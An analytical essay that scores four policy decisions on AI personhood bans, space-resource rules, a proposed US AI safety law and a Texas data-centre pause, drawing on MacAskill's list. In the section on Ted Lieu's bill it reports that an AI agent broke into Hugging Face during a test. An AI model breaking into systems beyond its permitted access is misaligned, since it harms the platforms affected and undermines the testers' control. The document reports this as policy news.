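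If nobody intervenes, more states will probably pass permanent bans, because a ban burdens nobody today and hardly anyone campaigns against it. But AI systems will also remain property in states without a ban. A ban makes a difference only once a court or a later legislature would otherwise have given them some legal standing, which may take decades or never happen. Contingency is therefore low, at least for the early years of a ban.

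MacAskill makes the case for high significance in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, his 2025 list of actions for improving the long-run future. He expects almost all future beings to be digital, since they could copy themselves quickly, use little energy and live where humans can't. If some of them can suffer, their legal status will matter more than almost anything else in law. He also expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. People who get used to owning AI workers will not want to give them up either, so even an ordinary law that allows this ownership would gain defenders.

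An early law could easily lock in the wrong answer in either direction. A permanent ban would be a terrible mistake if future systems have feelings. But if lawmakers gave digital beings the vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and control every election. MacAskill warns that granting too many rights too early could also make people more likely to lose control of AI. So someone who cares about AI welfare should not assume that opposing a ban is right.

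Supporters of the bans could reply that a state law, unlike a constitution, can be repealed by an ordinary majority in any later legislature once the evidence changes. That is a good reason to doubt that the bans will last forever, but a weaker reason to expect prompt correction, because laws tend to stay on the books and the beings with most to gain from repeal couldn't vote for it.

MacAskill suggests an expiry clause for new laws on questions like this, perhaps after 20 years. That seems sensible to ask of a legislature that is going to pass a ban anyway. The ban would still deal with the car crash, and someone would have to reconsider the question in the 2040s.

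### Who may own resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or any other celestial body. It is unclear on whether a company may keep what it mines there. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the resources they extract, and a few other countries have similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding agreements led by the United States, also accept mining.

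The main international forum is the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has more than 100 member countries and works by consensus. In 2021 its legal subcommittee set up a working group to study the existing law on space resources and propose an initial set of recommended principles, under a plan that runs to 2027. These principles would be binding only if countries put them into a treaty or their own laws. National governments therefore decide too, and the American government matters most, because American companies launch most of what goes into space.

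MacAskill describes a range of possible rules. Countries could ban certain uses of space resources, require international approval for large claims, or agree on informal norms. They could also adopt a rule that takes effect only when it is needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. One of his more specific suggestions is that any new space law could require international agreement for claims to resources outside the solar system. He thinks an advocate might get this clause in without much resistance, since nobody expects to use it soon.

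He expects that without such rules, whoever grabs the resources first will keep them. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Nearly all the other resources anyone could ever use are outside the solar system.

One objection is that later powers will ignore early rules. A country that could collect a million times the Earth's sunlight would have little to fear from other countries if it broke the principles of 2027. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is also a discouraging precedent. It committed its members to set up an international system for the Moon's resources when mining was about to become feasible, which was an early version of MacAskill's rule that starts when needed. Fewer than 20 countries joined, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

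Experts on space law don't take rapid expansion into space seriously, because they think it is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make it possible much sooner, and that there may be only a few years between people realising that large-scale settlement is coming and the settlement itself. Negotiators who are short of time often start from whatever text already exists.

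This argument is stronger the more evenly matched the powers are. If several countries reach the resources at about the same time, each may prefer any existing rule to a fight, but a country that is far ahead doesn't need a rule. The 1967 treaty has held for almost sixty years, but that is weak evidence for either view, because no country has yet had much to gain by breaking it.

### A national law on advanced AI

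The American government's main agreement with AI companies is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the White House meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest. The company chooses its own auditor, and nobody can enforce any of this, though the accord says its measures could later become law.

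#### What the main bill would do

The leading candidate for such a law is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties, which increase with the size of the company:

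- All of these developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a verification organisation that the government has licensed, and give it access to their records at any time.

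If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days after a full finding. A company could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules, and $10 million for defying an emergency order.

The Act would turn the accord's promise of outside auditing into a legal duty with penalties, and would apply to companies that never signed the accord. The accord's board committee does not appear in the summary.

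#### Floor or ceiling

The hardest question is what happens to existing state laws. As introduced, the Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, audits, and incident reports. The summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could then require no more than the national rule does in these areas.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would make the Act a floor. State laws that protect people more than the Act does would survive, and the Act would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite would also make companies disclose when they use AI systems to build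 new models with little human involvement.

Congress has other options. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, from June, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Both the freeze and the new audit rules would then have expired unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*). A bill by Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its systems.

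Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not apply to the event that prompted it. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. An advocate could do more good by getting those few words changed than by adding to the support for the bill.

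#### The votes, and what happens without them

From January 2027 the Democrats will hold the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and eleven to override a veto. President Trump has objected to anything that might hold the AI industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan agreement but calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

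If Congress passes nothing, states will keep making rules. In the autumn of 2026, California required audits of chatbots' risks to children, and New York banned chatbots from claiming to have emotions when they talk to children, among other things (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The White House has tried to stop some state laws without Congress. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a bill on safety plans for advanced AI, and the bill then died in that chamber. But none of the administration's moves is a statute (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

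Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that more state laws would make it harder for Congress to override them later. Each new law gains officials who enforce it and voters who expect it. But companies that have to follow a dozen state laws may become more willing to accept strict national rules in exchange for a single standard. Both will probably happen, which would make a ceiling less likely and a national law with real duties somewhat more likely.

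#### Could a national law make things worse?

Some supporters of AI regulation oppose particular bills that would regulate AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. His worry also applies to the FRONTIER Act, though less directly because the act would override less state law. If Congress limits how strict state rules can be and sets the limit too low, none of the 50 states can correct the mistake.

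Technology companies object that a floor would leave them with the same patchwork of state laws they have now. Their trade group, the CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. A floor would also require courts to make difficult comparisons. If a state requires more frequent audits and the national law requires more thorough ones, a court would have to decide which protects people more.

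The Act's computing threshold is also a problem. The summary says that officials could raise it from 10²⁶ operations by rule, but mentions no power to lower it. If engineers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, as they have tended to do, the Act will cover fewer and fewer of the models it was meant for. It could then stop mattering after ten years, even if it stayed in force for fifty. Letting officials move the threshold in both directions would fix this, and is the sort of dull amendment that a searcher should look for.

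### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, not to connect any new data centres until they had audited the projects waiting to join. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, over five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits.

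The order was narrower than it sounded. It could delay about 300 large projects, but KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that many others were not covered. The order did not apply in some 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) adds that sites generating all their own electricity might also be exempt. Cobler's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) reported that policy watchers doubted from the start that the audits would do much to curb growth.

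ERCOT finished its audit in November, and the state's environmental regulator resumed reviewing permits after a pause of less than four months. It soon approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The decision now belongs to Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November. She has promised to impose a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January and to keep it until lawmakers pass stricter rules. The legislature's 140-day session also begins in January. If she kept her promise and the legislature acted in that session, the whole interruption would last about a year. If she dropped it, approvals would continue under the rules regulators were already writing.

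The pause might matter more than its length suggests. It made companies disclose their owners, subsidies and water use, and it was part of a wider backlash in which American voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The audit could also lead to permanent rules, but most of the lasting effect would then come from those rules, and a searcher should score them separately.

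Earlier in the summer, Abbott told the utility commission to make data centres pay for the electric infrastructure they need. That directive looks like a better candidate for large long-run effects than the pause. Power lines last for decades and somebody will be paying for them the whole time, so the formula that divides the cost may matter for much longer than the audit. Most of the commission's policies on large users were under way before the governor's directives and came from a 2025 state law that had attracted far less attention.

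### Scoring the four decisions

The scores in the next table are illustrations. No study measured them, and another scorer could reasonably choose numbers ten times higher or lower. As before, the score is significance times persistence times contingency, and multiplying it by leverage gives the expected gain from a campaign. One point of significance is the value of one year of the Texas pause if it works as Abbott intended. The leverage figures assume a one-year, million-dollar campaign. For Texas, they describe the situation in July 2026, before Abbott acted.

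| Decision | Significance (points a year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Leverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state permanently bans AI personhood | 0.04 if AI systems never have interests; 100 if they do and other states copy the ban | 10 if Congress or the courts soon settle the matter; 90 if owners of AI systems defend the ban | 0.02 if AI systems would have had no legal standing anyway; 0.5 if they would soon have had some | 0.1 if the governing party is set on a ban; 0.4 if few legislators care |
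| UN principles require international approval for large claims in space | 0.01 if nobody mines at scale while they last; 100 if they settle who owns most resources | 10 if the first serious miner ignores them; 1,000 if rivals prefer a rule to a fight | 0.04 if later negotiators would write the same rule; 0.25 if they simply adopt the first text | 0.004 if all the governments take an interest; 0.1 if a few experts do the drafting |
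| Congress requires audits and reports, and keeps stronger state laws | 1 if companies would do most of this anyway; 25 if audits prevent disasters | 3 if it expires like the June draft; 75 if it lasts like other close decisions | 0.1 if state laws would do nearly as much; 0.4 if only Congress can reach every developer | 0.01 if large lobbies fight over every clause; 0.25 if the drafters still want advice |
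| Texas pauses data-centre approvals | 0.25 if companies build elsewhere; 1 if it works as intended | 0.3 if it ends with the audit; 1.2 if the new governor extends it | 0.25 if slow grid studies would have caused similar delays; 1 if they would not | 0.1 if the governor follows the polls; 2.5 if he listens to a few advisers |

To rank the decisions, we need one number from each range. The ordinary average of 0.04 and 100 is about 50, which ignores the low estimate almost completely. The geometric mean, the square root of the low figure times the high one, gives 2 and treats both ends alike. Using it throughout gives these results, with the gains in thousandths of a point:

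| Decision | Score (points) | Gain from the campaign | Confidence in the direction | Gain after allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI personhood ban | 6 | 12 | 55% | 1.2 |
| Space principles | 10 | 2 | 75% | 1 |
| National AI law | 15 | 7.5 | 75% | 3.75 |
| Texas pause | 0.15 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.15 |

The gain in the second column measures only the size of the effect. The last two columns allow for the chance that the campaigner is on the wrong side. Suppose she is 55 percent sure that a ban is bad, and the ban would do as much good if she is wrong as harm if she is right. Her expected gain is then only 0.55 minus 0.45, or a tenth, of the full gain. This adjustment moves the AI personhood ban from first place to second, behind the national law. Her uncertainty is also a reason for her to ask for an expiry date instead of trying to defeat the ban.

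Texas comes last in both columns, mainly because of its low persistence. With everything else unchanged, the pause would have to last about six years to match the national law's gain of 7.5. Raising any single number in the Texas row to its high estimate moves Texas no higher than third place.

#### The assumption that matters most

The ranking depends most on whether the space principles survive the first serious attempt to break them, because this affects both their significance and their persistence. If the principles collapse as soon as somebody can profit from breaking them, they will have been in force only while there was nothing to own, so both numbers will be at the low end. If they survive, both could be at the high end.

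With contingency and leverage at their middle values, the campaign for the space principles is then worth 0.002 thousandths of a point if the principles collapse, which ranks it last. If they survive, it is worth 2,000 thousandths, which ranks it first by a factor of more than 100. Its expected value is higher than the AI personhood ban's 12 thousandths if the principles have more than about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving, but nobody can tell whether that chance is 0.1 percent or 5 percent.

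This is more a reason to distrust the number than to put everything into space law. Someone who won't bet on tiny chances of vast benefits, or who counts only the next fifty years, will still rank the space principles near the bottom. Even a longtermist might do better to spend a little on studying what makes such rules survive, for example by asking why the great powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement.

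The campaign's estimated gain is next most sensitive to the guess about the AI personhood ban's significance. The gain rises from 0.24 with the low estimate to 600 with the high one. The ban's significance depends largely on whether AI systems will ever have interests of their own. Philosophers and scientists have not settled that question, and a legislature cannot settle it by declaring AI systems "nonsentient".

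The estimated gain from the national law is much less sensitive. Moving any one of its four numbers to its low or high estimate changes the gain by at most a factor of five. A cautious funder may prefer the law for that reason, even if she suspects that one of the other two is worth more.

### MacAskill's list

MacAskill's list includes two of the four decisions, AI rights and space governance. He thinks a permanent outcome is considerably more likely for space, but sees a better opportunity for public work on AI rights, because interest will grow as AI systems become more like people. In the table, the space principles likewise have higher persistence, and the AI ban has ten times the leverage. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because several of the reasons in the table are his.

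The national law matches only parts of the list. He suggests mandatory safety tests for AI systems that help develop other AI systems, and the disclosure rule in Trahan's rewrite is a modest step in that direction. He doesn't discuss whether a national law should override state laws, although that may determine whether anyone can correct a weak national law.

The Texas pause loosely resembles one proposal on the list. MacAskill suggests that countries agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, so that AI doesn't transform industry faster than governments can cope with. A pause in one state doesn't achieve this, because companies can build in another. His proposal would require the United States and China to cooperate, and he thinks they might, since neither government would want an economy that doubled every six months.

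MacAskill's proposal for temporary laws applies to several of these cases. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years, and describes Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which helped to persuade other countries to join an American-led project. A similar arrangement might help an AI law pass a divided Congress. An expiry date would suit the space principles badly, because a rule that expires after 20 years may be gone before anyone has mined anything. MacAskill's idea of a rule that takes effect at a certain level of activity makes more sense for those principles.

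The main difference between MacAskill's list and the search is that the list is less specific. MacAskill surveys whole areas, gives no scores and few dates, and warns that many of his ideas will probably turn out to be mistaken or even harmful. Someone with a year and a million dollars needs to know which committee is meeting and which clause it is debating, and his list rarely includes that detail.

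A search for policy decisions has the opposite weakness, because a calendar of bills and treaties leaves out decisions made outside government. Several of MacAskill's proposals concern choices that AI companies make for themselves. He would like them to build systems that have good moral character, admit moral uncertainty and push back when a powerful user asks for something wrong. If he is right that leaders will soon rely on AI advice for their most important decisions, a few employees writing a training document may have more influence than the legislators in all four cases.
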